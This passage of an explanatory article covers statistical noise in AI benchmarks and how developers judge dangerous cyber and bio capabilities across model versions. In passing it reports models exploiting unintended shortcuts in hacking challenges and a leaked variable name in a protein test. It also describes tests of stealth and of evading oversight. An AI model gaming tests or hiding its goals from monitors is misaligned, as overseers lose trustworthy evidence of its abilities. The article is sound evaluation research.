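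Rerun noise and real item-level changes also contribute separately to the error in the total. In the example, the paired variance is 0.12/1,000, of which 0.08/1,000 comes from chance in the answers and 0.04/1,000 from the versions' different strengths. With K attempts per item, the standard error becomes

√[(0.04 + 0.08/K) / 1,000]

Five attempts at each question reduce it from 1.1 points to 0.75, but further attempts can't bring it below 0.63, because a different 1,000 questions might have suited the versions differently. That limit disappears if the tester cares only about these questions. Wang notes that the intervals published for Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 agent tasks, include only the noise from reruns, which is right only if the results aren't meant to generalise beyond those tasks.

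Wang finds that rerun noise is usually the larger part of the total noise, so averaging over reruns helps a lot. On HumanEval's 164 problems, at about 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

Lowering the temperature is no substitute for averaging over repeated attempts. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test on which a model's chances of answering each item correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature 0, the model gets each item either always right or always wrong. Reruns then agree perfectly, but the variance between items triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and further attempts can't reduce it.

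### Summaries of many runs

The simplest summary of K runs is the unanimity rate, the share of items that get the same mark in every run. It equals 1 minus the gap between the at-least-once and every-time scores. Suppose the old version in the example always solves 720 items, never solves 120, and solves each of the other 160 half the time. This gives the required score of 80% and noise floor of 8%. Unanimity is 92% over two runs, 88% over three and 85% over five, so a unanimity rate means little without the number of runs.

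A related figure is the share of attempts that gave the most common answer, which Kamal and colleagues used for rewordings. It has the same weakness, and it also looks high for a model that guesses. A model that answers yes-or-no questions by coin toss averages 0.69 over five attempts.

A model that gets everything wrong scores well on both measures, because it is unanimous on every item. Sadrieh therefore also reports the variance across templates for "solvable" items alone, those that the model gets right under at least one template. This removes the advantage of failing everything, but the solvable items may differ between models, so the models' figures may be based on different questions.

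The intraclass correlation, or ICC, measures how much of the variation in marks comes from stable differences between items:

ICC = Var(pᵢ) / [Var(pᵢ) + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)] = 1 − noise floor / [2P(1 − P)]

where P is the total score. In the example it is 1 − 0.08/0.32 = 0.75. This is also the κ we would expect between two runs of the same version, which gives the earlier 0.625 a proper reference point. An update that changed no solve probabilities would have produced a κ of about 0.75, so the real shortfall is 0.125 and not 0.375.

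A high ICC doesn't mean that the model answers uncertain items consistently. The earlier 1,000-item benchmark, with 600 items always solved, 200 never solved and 200 solved half of the time, has an ICC of 0.76, but the ICC for the 200 uncertain items alone is zero. The reliability figure behind Cacioli's Reliable Change Index is high for the same reason. Adding very easy and very hard items to a benchmark will raise both the ICC and this reliability figure, even if the model doesn't change.

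The ICC also shows what goes wrong when someone counts repeated attempts as extra questions. *GYROval* (2026) gives the standard correction from survey research, the design effect, which for K attempts per item is

1 + ICC × (K − 1)

With ten attempts per item and an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.75, the design effect is 7.75. The 10,000 marks therefore carry as much information as about 1,290 independent ones, and an analyst who treats them all as independent will report a standard error 2.8 times too small. Averaging each item's attempts first and treating each average as one observation corrects this.

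Hierarchical models estimate the solve probabilities of all items together, using results from the whole benchmark to moderate each item's estimate. In a typical model, the log-odds of success are the sum of a configuration effect, an item effect, and an interaction between the two. The spread of the interaction term measures how much the update changed the log-odds on individual items beyond the average change.

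A simpler hierarchical model assumes that solve probabilities follow a beta distribution, which can take the U shape that Wang found. After s successes in K attempts, the estimate for an item is

(s + MP) / (K + M), where M = (1 − ICC)/ICC

In the example, M is 1/3. An item that the model failed all three times gets an estimate of 0.08 instead of 0, and one that it solved all three times gets 0.98 instead of 1. These estimates are better on average, but they depend on the assumed distribution, and an item that the model can never solve also gets 0.08. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* similarly cautions that, for questions grouped by passage, a statistical model with a single variance for all groups is only an approximation if some passages have far more redundant questions than others. It recommends checking the result against Miller's estimator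 on held-out data.

Kamal and colleagues instead used a generalized estimating equation, which estimates average effects while accounting for correlation between answers to the same item. It therefore suits questions about kinds of prompts or datasets rather than single items.

### How many repeats an item needs

If an item's true solve probability is p, its success rate over K attempts has a standard error of √[p(1 − p)/K]. For a 95% margin of ±m, a tester therefore needs about

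K = 3.84 × p(1 − p) / m²

| Margin | Attempts if p = 0.5 | Attempts if p = 0.9 or 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.20 | 24 | 9 |
| ±0.10 | 96 | 35 |
| ±0.05 | 384 | 138 |

Since p is unknown beforehand, the middle column is the safe one to use for planning. Measuring a change between two versions to the same margin takes twice as many attempts on each version. A margin of ±0.20 therefore requires 48 attempts per version, which is consistent with Xu and Wu's use of fifty attempts and a 20-point threshold.

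The formula fails when an item has no successes, because the estimated error is then zero. If the true solve probability is p, the chance that all K attempts fail is (1 − p)^K. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on p of 1 − 0.05^(1/K). Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a solve probability of up to 26%, and it takes 299 failures in a row to bring the limit below 1%.

Measuring every item in the example to within ±0.10 would take 96,000 attempts per version. Estimating excess churn takes only two runs of each version, because it averages over the whole benchmark. Testers can study individual items with fewer attempts by running each version once, then repeating only the 120 items that switched. They should estimate the solve probabilities of those items from the new attempts alone, because the first marks were used to select the items and will exaggerate the change. This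 plan misses items whose solve probabilities changed but whose first marks stayed the same.

Testing many items at once is also a problem, because with 1,000 items and a 5% significance level, up to about 50 unchanged items could appear to have changed. The corrections that *evalci* applies to comparisons between models also work for items. One of them, the Benjamini-Hochberg method, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged items, which is usually what matters to a customer with a list of broken tasks.

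### A minimum report

A developer can report the essential figures for an update in a short table. This one uses the running example, with two runs of each version. The totals, gains and losses come from each version's first run.

| Quantity | Value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Items | 1,000 | – |
| Score, old version | 80.0% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Score, new version | 80.0% | 77.5% to 82.5% |
| Difference (paired) | 0.0 points | −2.1 to +2.1 |
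| Gains | 60 | – |
| Losses | 60 | – |
| Churn | 12.0% | 10.1% to 14.2% |
| Noise floor, each version | 8.0% | 6.5% to 9.8% |
| Excess churn | 4.0 points | 2.5 to 5.5 |
| κ between versions | 0.625 | 0.56 to 0.69 |
| κ between reruns | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 |

A customer can tell from these rows that the total is steady to within about two points, that a third of the churn is real, and that the new version, in its first run, failed 60 of the 800 items the old version had solved (7.5%).

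The report also has to state the configuration. Blagojevich and Sunderland advise running both models on the same serving software, recording which kernel actually ran, restarting the compressed copy more than once, and publishing the largest difference between restarts. They also count changes from one wrong answer to another separately from gains and losses. Their repeats used 2,400 of the 31,275 questions, so measuring a noise floor need not take as much computation as another full evaluation.

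The last part of the report is a file with one row per item and one column per run. Without it, nobody else can compare the new version with a third model item by item.

### Publishing the marks

Goel and colleagues, citing a 2023 paper by Burnell and colleagues, urge researchers to release each model's answer to every item along with its score. Publishing these results lets other people answer questions the original testers didn't consider. Wang could compare more than 100,000 pairs of models mainly because leaderboards such as SWE-bench had released item-level results. Wang also asks leaderboards to publish several attempts per item, so that readers can distinguish real differences between models from variation between reruns.

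The main argument against publication is contamination. Questions and answers put online can end up in the training data of later models, and high scores may then reflect memory, as Lunardi and colleagues suspected. Transcripts carry the same risk, because a correct transcript contains the answer.

Most of the statistics above can be calculated without the questions or answers. A file with an arbitrary number for each item and a 1 (correct) or 0 (incorrect) for each run is enough for churn, κ, the paired error, excess churn and the ICC. To include changes between wrong answers, the testers can replace each answer with a code that is meaningful only within that item, so that readers can see whether two answers match but not what they were. The item numbers have to stay the same from one release to the next so that readers can pair the results.

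Readers can't tell from bare marks whether the lost items have anything in common. They also can't catch a faulty question or a grader that rejected a correct answer, and both errors affected several of the studies described earlier. A topic label for each item would help with the first problem. For the second, the testers could give an outside auditor access to the full transcripts, or retire a random part of the benchmark after each release and publish that part in full.

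## Counting solved tasks near a danger threshold

AI developers use some test suites to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), every member of this industry group has published a framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk. Suites for dangerous capabilities are often short, and testers may run a model on each task a hundred times. Churn therefore works differently on these suites than on a benchmark of thousands of questions that a model answers once.

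### From test results to a finding

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes one such process. The company defines "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model without safeguards could raise the risk of severe harm. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the first level if it helps enough with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm. No benchmark measures this directly, so Google DeepMind studied at least ten of the highest-impact cyberattacks of the past 15 years, asked experts what each phase had cost the attackers, and estimated how much of the work AI could automate. It then built challenges that test the skills such attacks require: reconnaissance, writing and using tools, and avoiding detection.

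A result above the alert threshold means that the model may reach the critical level before the company next assesses it, but doesn't show that the model is already there. Cybersecurity experts decide that by reviewing the results, with a safety margin for the limits of the tests. If they can't rule out that the model has reached the critical level, the company applies safeguards accordingly.

OpenAI bases some of its thresholds on human scores. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the threshold on 322 virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, about 80 questions above the threshold and far more than rerun noise could produce. The threshold for another biology test comes from 12 scientists, so it depends on the scores of two or three people and may be less certain than the model's score.

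The treatment of refusals can also matter more than churn. On a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, below the 80% threshold. OpenAI counts refusals and safe partial answers as successes to avoid underestimating the model. This added 16 successes and raised the score to 90%, above the threshold.

Safeguards are part of the configuration being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers one model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks, so the two forms could have different results on many items even with the same underlying ability.

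### Gemini 3 Pro's 11 out of 12

Google DeepMind's original cyber suite has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard. In every challenge, the model has to obtain a "flag", a piece of protected text that proves the attack worked. Testers give the model 10 to 200 attempts at each challenge and count it as solved if at least one succeeds.

Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. This took it above the alert threshold. However, it solved none of 13 newer challenges that simulate an attack from start to finish, and Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below the critical level.

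Gemini 3 Pro failed only one hard challenge, so it failed at most one that a Gemini 2.5 model had solved. Compared with that model, it either gained five challenges and lost none, or gained six and lost one.

It is less clear how much of the gain came from the model itself, because the configurations differed. Gemini 3 Pro had web search, a tool for reading long files and a higher step limit. It made 75 attempts per challenge, compared with 100 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 200 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google DeepMind warns that the results are not strictly comparable. It lists larger attempt budgets among Gemini 3 Pro's advantages, but by its own figures both 2.5 models had more attempts.

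On two of the 11 challenges, Gemini 3 Pro found a shortcut that the designers hadn't intended. Experts read the transcripts and judged that the model could probably have solved both in the intended way, so they counted both as solved, out of caution. Excluding them would have lowered the score from 11 to 9 out of 12.

The zero on the newer challenges also doesn't rule out some ability to solve them. If Gemini 3 Pro made 75 attempts at each, an unsolved challenge could still have a solve probability of up to 3.9%. Multi-stage challenges also hide partial ability, because a model must complete every stage to solve one. Google DeepMind gives an example with four stages: reconnaissance, exploiting a weakness, mapping the network and exploiting a second weakness. A model that succeeds at each stage 30% of the time will complete all four in only 0.8% of attempts, while one that succeeds 60% of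 the time will complete them in 13%. Scores on a suite of such challenges can therefore stay near zero while the model improves, and then rise quickly.

### How the number of attempts changes the score

With enough attempts, even a task that the model rarely solves will probably count as solved.

| Solve probability | 10 attempts | 75 attempts | 100 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
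| 0.1% | 1% | 7% | 10% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 53% | 63% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 98% | 99% | nearly 100% |

On 12 tasks, each change of result moves the score by 8.3 points. Suppose a model always solves eight of the 12 and solves each of the other four 1% of the time, and the developer has set the alert threshold at ten solved tasks. (These numbers are invented. The text of the Gemini report doesn't give its threshold as a number of challenges.)

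| Attempts per task | Tasks solved, on average | Chance of reaching the alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.4 | 5% |
| 75 | 10.1 | 73% |
| 100 | 10.5 | 86% |
| 200 | 11.5 | 99% |

The model is the same in every row, so a developer who changes the number of attempts between two versions can cause or prevent an alert without any change in the model's ability.

Chance also affects whether the alert is triggered. If the developer repeated the whole test at 75 attempts per task, about two of the 12 results would switch between solved and unsolved on average, and 39% of the time only one of the two tests would trigger the alert.

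Pooling attempts does make most results steadier. A task that the model solves half of the time will practically never fail 75 times in a row. What remains is a narrower band of uncertain tasks. Two full repeats disagree most often about a task when K attempts have an even chance of including a success, which happens at a solve probability of

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/K) ≈ 0.69/K

If a task counts as solved when any attempt succeeds, its result is most likely to change between runs when the chance of success on each attempt is 50% with one attempt, 6.7% with ten and 0.9% with 75. With 75 attempts, a task has a 10% to 90% chance of counting as solved only if its chance of success on each attempt is between 0.14% and 3.0%. Few tasks on an ordinary benchmark would fall in that range. A danger suite may have more of them, because its designers pick tasks at the limit of what models can do.

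### When one success is enough

At-least-once scoring assumes that the person making the attempts can tell which one worked. In a hacking challenge, they can tell because a successful attempt yields the flag. Google DeepMind applies the same reasoning to RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, and takes the best score from 16 runs. For one task, which hides the score from the agent, it uses the average instead, because the agent can't tell which attempt was best.

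If one of a model's 75 answers to a laboratory question is right, someone without training may also not know which. An average score is more informative in this case. Google DeepMind reports one for its multiple-choice questions in biology and chemistry, after shuffling the options and asking each question several times. OpenAI's score of 41.36% on 108 questions about laboratory protocols does not correspond to a whole number of correct answers, so it is probably also an average over several runs.

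How useful a rare success is also depends on the consequences of failure. Someone writing an exploit against their own copy of a program can fail a hundred times without anyone noticing. On a live network, one failed attempt may alert the defenders, so an attacker needs a high solve probability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives better evidence of reliability than a score that counts tasks solved at least once. The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 runs (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026), which implies a solve probability of at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The quickest run cost about $50 (Thesis9, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026). The institute had switched off the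 model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start, so its success rate against a defended company could be much lower.

### Pooling across prompts and scaffolds

Testers can also combine results from different prompts, or from different scaffolds, the software that lets a model run commands and use tools. The share of tasks that at least one of two configurations solves is

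share solved by either = (pA + pB + churn) / 2

If two prompts each solve half of the tasks, together they may solve anywhere from half (no churn) to all of them (100% churn). If their successes were independent, together they would solve three quarters.

Varying the prompt can reveal solvable tasks that repeating one prompt would miss. Suppose half of all reasonable prompts give a model a 2% chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the other half give it no chance. A tester who picks one prompt at random and uses it 75 times has a 39% chance of seeing a success. A tester who picks a new prompt at random for each of the 75 attempts has a 53% chance. Faghih and colleagues found the same effect on ordinary questions.

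Pooling results across scaffolds doesn't always add much. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)*, Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues (2026) ran one mid-range model through four scaffolds on 33 hacking challenges. The model solved 15, 15, 10 and 7 challenges with the individual scaffolds, and 17 different challenges across all four.

These counts also show how the sets of solved challenges overlapped. The scaffold with 10 successes solved two challenges that no other scaffold solved, so the other three solved only 15 between them. The two scaffolds with 15 successes must therefore have solved the same 15, which included all seven that the weakest scaffold solved. Replacing one of the best scaffolds with the one that solved 10 would have lost seven challenges and gained two.

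The model seems to have set most of the limit here, while the scaffold affected how much of the model's ability showed. That may not hold for a stronger model or a different suite. Even here, a tester who used only the two best scaffolds would have missed two challenges that the model could solve.

### Which tasks the model solves

Suppose an attack requires three skills, each tested by one task in a suite of 12. The old version of a model solves six tasks, including two of those three. The new version still solves six, but it has lost an unrelated task and gained the missing one, so it can now complete the attack.

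The total number of solved tasks gives some information about this risk. If every set of solved tasks were equally likely, a model that solves six of the 12 would have all three skills needed for an attack 9% of the time. That chance rises to 38% at nine tasks and 75% at 11. Real tasks differ in difficulty, and the attack skills may be the hardest in the suite, so the true chances could be much lower.

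A swap can also reduce the danger if the model can no longer do a step that the plan needs. But losses may not offset gains when people can still use the old version, because an attacker could give each step to whichever version can do it. If an updated model solves two new tasks but fails two it used to solve, someone with both versions can solve two more tasks than before. This matters most for models with downloadable weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the old version.

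ExploitBench, one of OpenAI's cyber tests, pools partial steps in a similar way. It has 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. For each one, the grader checks for 16 signs of progress, and the score counts every sign that appears in any of five attempts. The model gets full credit for a vulnerability if any attempt achieves arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program. Two attempts that each get halfway by different routes can therefore score higher together than either would alone, even if neither produces a working exploit.

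Astra scored 100% on this test, but OpenAI thinks that exposure to old vulnerabilities in training may have inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned vulnerability and succeeded by using a different one it recalled. Either vulnerability would serve a real attacker, but a tester comparing two versions item by item can no longer tell from the score whether the model can exploit the one that the item was meant to test. ExploitGym, another suite in the same system card, uses a model judge to confirm that each successful exploit used the intended vulnerability.

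### Margins and expert judgment

Setting the alert threshold below the level of real concern can allow for most of the chance variation. In the 12-task example with 75 attempts, the standard deviation of the total is one task, so a margin of two tasks would cover most unlucky runs. Even if all 12 tasks were as uncertain as possible, the standard deviation would be only 1.7 tasks. But two tasks are a sixth of the suite, and a margin based on chance doesn't cover a change of tools or prompt, which can affect many tasks at once.

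Experts can examine what the total leaves out. Google DeepMind's reviewers read the transcripts behind the two shortcuts and could also have recognised a newly solved task that completed an attack, so their verdict does not depend mechanically on whether the count is 10 or 11.

However, the definitions behind such verdicts can change between versions. An earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, reached an alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better on one set of biology tests and showed no significant change on a virology test, but did not reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind had revised its framework in the meantime and considers the new threshold a better match for real-world harm. Even if it is, a change in alert status between models can come from a new threshold as well as from a change in the model.

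Google DeepMind added Tracked Capability Levels to the framework in some areas in April 2026 (Google DeepMind, 2025). ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary from a service that tracks company documents, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro was also above the cyber alert threshold but below the critical level. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* now lists Gemini 4 Argon, with a card updated in October 2026, so the 11 of 12 result no longer measures Google's best model.

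### What happens when models solve the suite

A nearly solved test leaves little room for churn, and several cyber tests are now nearly solved. By September 2026, OpenAI had retired the two suites it used to assess High cyber capability because its models had saturated them. On SRE-Bench, which asks models to work out how 262 compiled programs function, Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, compared with 68.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

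Expert judgment now has a larger role in OpenAI's findings. OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that test results and expert assessments meant it could not rule out critical cyber capability in Astra. The September 3 system card concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level, based partly on a demonstration against real software. Astra had to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in a widely used browser and an operating system, while experts supervised but gave no hints.

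Astra produced a working browser exploit after 29 hours, but the experts found that the build it attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra adapted the exploit to the official release in another 12 hours. It also broke through the operating system's protections within 12 hours. A count of solved tasks hardly matters here, because the Critical level concerns whether a model can do such things at all, and one verified exploit of a hardened target is stronger evidence than several extra points on a benchmark.

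The harder tests that replace saturated ones can be very short, so each item matters more. CyScenarioBench, run by the security company Irregular, has ten long attack scenarios, each worth ten points. Astra solved nine at least once, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved six. Astra's average success rate was 59%, so it often failed even on scenarios it could solve. The noise floor for single attempts could be as high as 41%, based on these figures. A tester who ran each scenario once might have found Astra leading Sol by anything from a small margin to a very large one.

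More losses can go unnoticed in a longer suite. On FrontierCyber, Irregular's set of 226 challenges in real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34. Astra may have solved all 34 of the challenges Sol solved or none of them, so churn between the two models could be from 23% to 53%. The upper end is very unlikely, but the published counts don't rule it out.

OpenAI breaks down Astra's ten successes on Sandbox Bench, an internal suite of 22 challenges, by type of target: four of five runtimes (the software that executes programs), five of 14 file parsers and one of three proxies. Sol solved only one target, a runtime, so Astra can have failed at most one that Sol solved. For SRE-Bench, OpenAI gives both the single-attempt score and the score within four attempts. But neither the text of the Astra card nor that of the Gemini 3 Pro report lists which cyber challenges each model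 solved, so outsiders can't count gains and losses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests that inform each threshold decision from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results the company relied on and where churn might have affected a decision.

### Direct evidence is scarce

The Gemini 3 Pro report comes closest to item-level evidence in its tests of stealth and situational awareness. The stealth challenges require the model to pursue a hidden goal without raising suspicion, and the awareness challenges require it to recognise its own situation, for example by noticing that a setting limits its output length and changing that setting. Google DeepMind ran these tests on a similar earlier version of the model, with 50 attempts per challenge.

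The report describes Gemini 3 Pro's results as broadly similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models, but scores on individual challenges moved in different directions. They rose notably on two awareness challenges, "read logs" and "approved directories", and fell far below the Gemini 2.5 models' scores on a stealth challenge called "Oversight Pattern". The report states that Gemini 3 Pro scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro in many cases. These are graded scores, so they don't give a churn figure, and comparing single test campaigns can't separate lasting changes from differences in the set-up.

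OpenAI's card reports a starker case, on a test of choosing which designed protein will bind to a target. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.6% and Astra scored 0.0%, so Astra failed every task that Sol had solved. This result is weak evidence of Astra's ability in biology, because a variable name in the test environment revealed that only one of the five candidates was correct, and some interim versions of the model had noticed. OpenAI has retired the test.

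Astra's overall scores on other biology benchmarks are mixed. OpenAI's card reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra set a record on a virology test but scored 61.6% on another biology benchmark, where Sol had scored 67.6%. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) also found mixed changes relative to earlier models, with no distinct step up in biological capability.

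The closest study on repeated and reworded tests measures behaviour instead of ability. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) offered models a choice between a 50% chance of winning 20 play-money tokens and a certain payment of 5 to 15 tokens. It presented each of the 11 payments 50 times and used the answers to estimate the certainty equivalent, the payment at which the model would be indifferent between the two options. A model that chooses only by average payoff should switch at about 10 tokens, and a cautious one will switch at a lower payment.

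They then changed details that should make no difference, such as the order of the options, the format of the answer and the wording. The prompt had 37 variants with the same information and 31 with an added sentence. The figures below are spreads in tokens, so a lower number means a steadier model.

| Model | Repeating the same prompt | Rewording it | Showing the 11 choices together or separately |
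|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.002 | 0.004 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.030 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.034 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.312 | 0.860 | 1.459 |

Mikaelson and colleagues write that Claude Opus 5 was substantially more stable than the other three models, but their figures show the opposite. Neither repetition nor these changes had much effect on the other three. Among 15 OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, newer and larger models were steadier, with a few exceptions.

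The greater steadiness of newer models is encouraging for tests of how models behave, but it is weak evidence about tests of dangerous capability. Mikaelson and colleagues think newer models are steadier because they more often calculate the expected payoffs and pick the larger one. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is worded, but there is no such formula for finding a way into a network.

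The experiment also used only one gamble, and Mikaelson and colleagues caution that choices in lotteries may not predict what an agent does in a realistic task. Their figures for rewording leave out the most variable fifth of the variants, about seven of the 37. A zero in the table therefore doesn't mean every wording led to the same choice, and someone trying to get a model to take a dangerous risk needs only one wording that works.

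## Reusing danger tests for a changed model

A full round of danger tests takes weeks and involves many people. For Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind ran a persuasion study with 610 participants and had experts try to get the model to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The machine-learning tests alone took 24 two-hour runs on each of five tasks, or 240 hours of agent time. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, suggests at least 20 business days for most tests.

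Models change faster than that. Training produces many checkpoints, and smaller variants and updates follow the main release. Google published its model card for Gemini 3 Flash a month after the safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. Developers therefore often apply results from a model they have tested to one they haven't.

### From one checkpoint to the next

Google DeepMind ran its full set of weapons tests on a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. The outside testing and the stealth and situational-awareness tests also used an earlier version. The company then checked the final version on general tests of skills such as coding and reasoning, found no material change in capability, and relied on the earlier results.

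It also ran limited extra weapons tests on the final version and found too little evidence of change to justify a full repeat. It describes no extra tests for stealth and awareness, where it expected similar performance. The published results for hacking, machine-learning research, persuasion and multiple-choice biology do come from the final version.

This reasoning assumes that checkpoints with similar general scores have similar dangerous abilities. But equal totals can hide churn, and few general benchmark questions measure dangerous skills. Suppose 20 questions out of 1,000 depend on a skill that an attacker needs, and accuracy on those 20 rises by 20 percentage points. The total rises by only 0.4 points. At 12% churn, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 points, so the rise would be too small to distinguish from noise.

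If testers have found a model to be below a dangerous level, only gains on dangerous tasks can undermine that finding. Losses can make it overly cautious. The results therefore carry over to a changed model if it makes few such gains, or if the tasks it newly solves don't help an attacker.

Whether danger tests can be reused after an update that adds only a few abilities depends on how far the model was from being dangerous. Suppose there are 20 attack plans, and the update has a 3% chance of adding any particular step that the model couldn't do before. Assuming the gains are independent, the chance that the model can now complete at least one plan is 46% if it was missing one step in each, and 1.8% if it was missing two. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of the 13 simulated attacks, but we can't tell from that result whether it was one stage short or several.

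Google DeepMind also considered early results from a laboratory trial in which novices used AI models, including the older Gemini 2.5 Pro. Such a trial can show how well AI advice translates into physical lab work, but it can't set an upper limit on what a stronger successor could contribute.

### From a larger model to a smaller one

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) relies on a different inference. Flash is less capable than Pro, and Pro had not reached any critical level, so the company concluded that Flash was unlikely to reach one and used the Pro results.

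In its strictest form, this inference requires that Flash solve no dangerous task that Pro fails. But the smallest BERT model was truly better than the largest on at least 3.9% of items, although its total score was 10 points lower. A model that is stronger on most tests can even score lower on a whole benchmark. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on most of OpenAI's danger tests but scored six points lower on one of SecureBio's biology benchmarks.

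The comparison table in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) also shows Muse Spark 1.2 leading Gemini 3.7 Flash by 57 to 56 on an index that combines many tests, but Gemini leads on four of the five other tests with scores for both models. On long software tasks, it leads by 65.3% to 54.9%. These two models come from different companies. Gemini 3 Flash probably resembles Gemini 3 Pro much more closely than they resemble each other, because Google built it from Pro.

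Google DeepMind also didn't need the strict form to hold, because Flash could beat Pro on a few tasks and still be below the critical level. Pro failed only one of the 12 hard hacking challenges, so Flash could have gained at most one. But Pro scored zero on the 13 simulated attacks, so Flash could have gained on any of them, and the case for reuse there depends on the general gap between the models and on expert judgment.

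Some developers rerun only some of the tests on a changed model. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reuses Grok 4's assessments of autonomous hacking and of radiological and nuclear risks, but reports new results on biology, chemistry and hacking benchmarks. On these, a near-final checkpoint came close to Grok 4 but remained below it. Short benchmarks like these would catch a variant with an unexpectedly high total score, but they are less useful for detecting changes on individual tasks. Grok 4 Fast solved 12 of 40 hacking challenges (30%), and those 12 could include some that Grok 4 failed.

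By August 2026, Google DeepMind was testing a Flash model directly. Gemini 3.7 Flash reached the alert thresholds for both hacking and weapons, although Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the weapons threshold nine months earlier. The weapons alert came from tests by experts, some of whom obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both scenarios they tried. The model was also similar to Gemini 3.1 Pro on stealth and stronger on situational awareness. A smaller model can overtake an older large model within months, even though it may be weaker than the large model of its own generation.

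### Mixed results within one suite

Gemini 3 Pro's stealth and awareness tests show how a set of danger tests can look stable overall while scores on individual tasks change. Google DeepMind counts three of 11 awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges as solved. Two awareness scores rose compared with the Gemini 2.5 models, and one stealth score fell sharply.

Chance alone probably doesn't explain large changes here. If the 50 attempts at each challenge are independent, the standard error is at most 0.07 for a model's average score, which ranges from 0 to 1, and at most 0.10 for the difference between two models. Differences in the test set-up could still have contributed.

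Whether the fall offsets the rises depends on how the skills combine. Google DeepMind argues that to cause severe harm, a model needs both basic situational awareness and stealth at the level of the best humans. If so, poor stealth is reassuring even when awareness improves. But the company measured stealth on an earlier checkpoint, and similar coding or reasoning scores are weak evidence that the released model was equally poor at it.

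The comparison with Gemini 2.5 spans a whole model generation, so it probably overstates how much two neighbouring checkpoints differ. Running the suite on both the earlier checkpoint and the final one would have measured that difference directly.

### When the rules require a new test

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a later version of a model needs a full assessment if it has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and if the company believes the change could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. To judge the first condition, the company looks at the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and general benchmark scores. It may also run light versions of the danger tests, but the framework doesn't require them.

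The process Google DeepMind described for Gemini 3 Pro had only the first condition, so the newer rule lets the company skip a full assessment in more cases. However, the company takes the more cautious approach of comparing each new version with the last one it fully assessed, so small improvements should eventually add up to a material one.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets deadlines for analysing risk but doesn't prescribe a test for each changed model. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, it must analyse any newly released model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy gives no number for "significantly". Anthropic can also analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the long chapter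 on misalignment devotes one section of about a page to models other than the two main ones.

The EU code has the most detailed rules. Under it, developers run light tests at trigger points that they choose and justify. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from an organisation that evaluates AI models, suggests testing at each doubling of effective computing power, after each phase of post-training, and before giving a model new tools. If a deliberate change materially alters a model's capabilities, the code requires a full assessment before the developer releases the changed model. The European Commission's examples of such changes include further post-training, extra tools and more computing power when answering. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

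One exception is for a "similarly safe or safer" model. The developer compares it with a reference model that has passed a full assessment or was on the market before the code's publication. The new model must meet three conditions:

- It creates no materially different risk scenario.
- Its scores on light benchmarks of both general and risk-specific ability are all equal to or below the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. Developers may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
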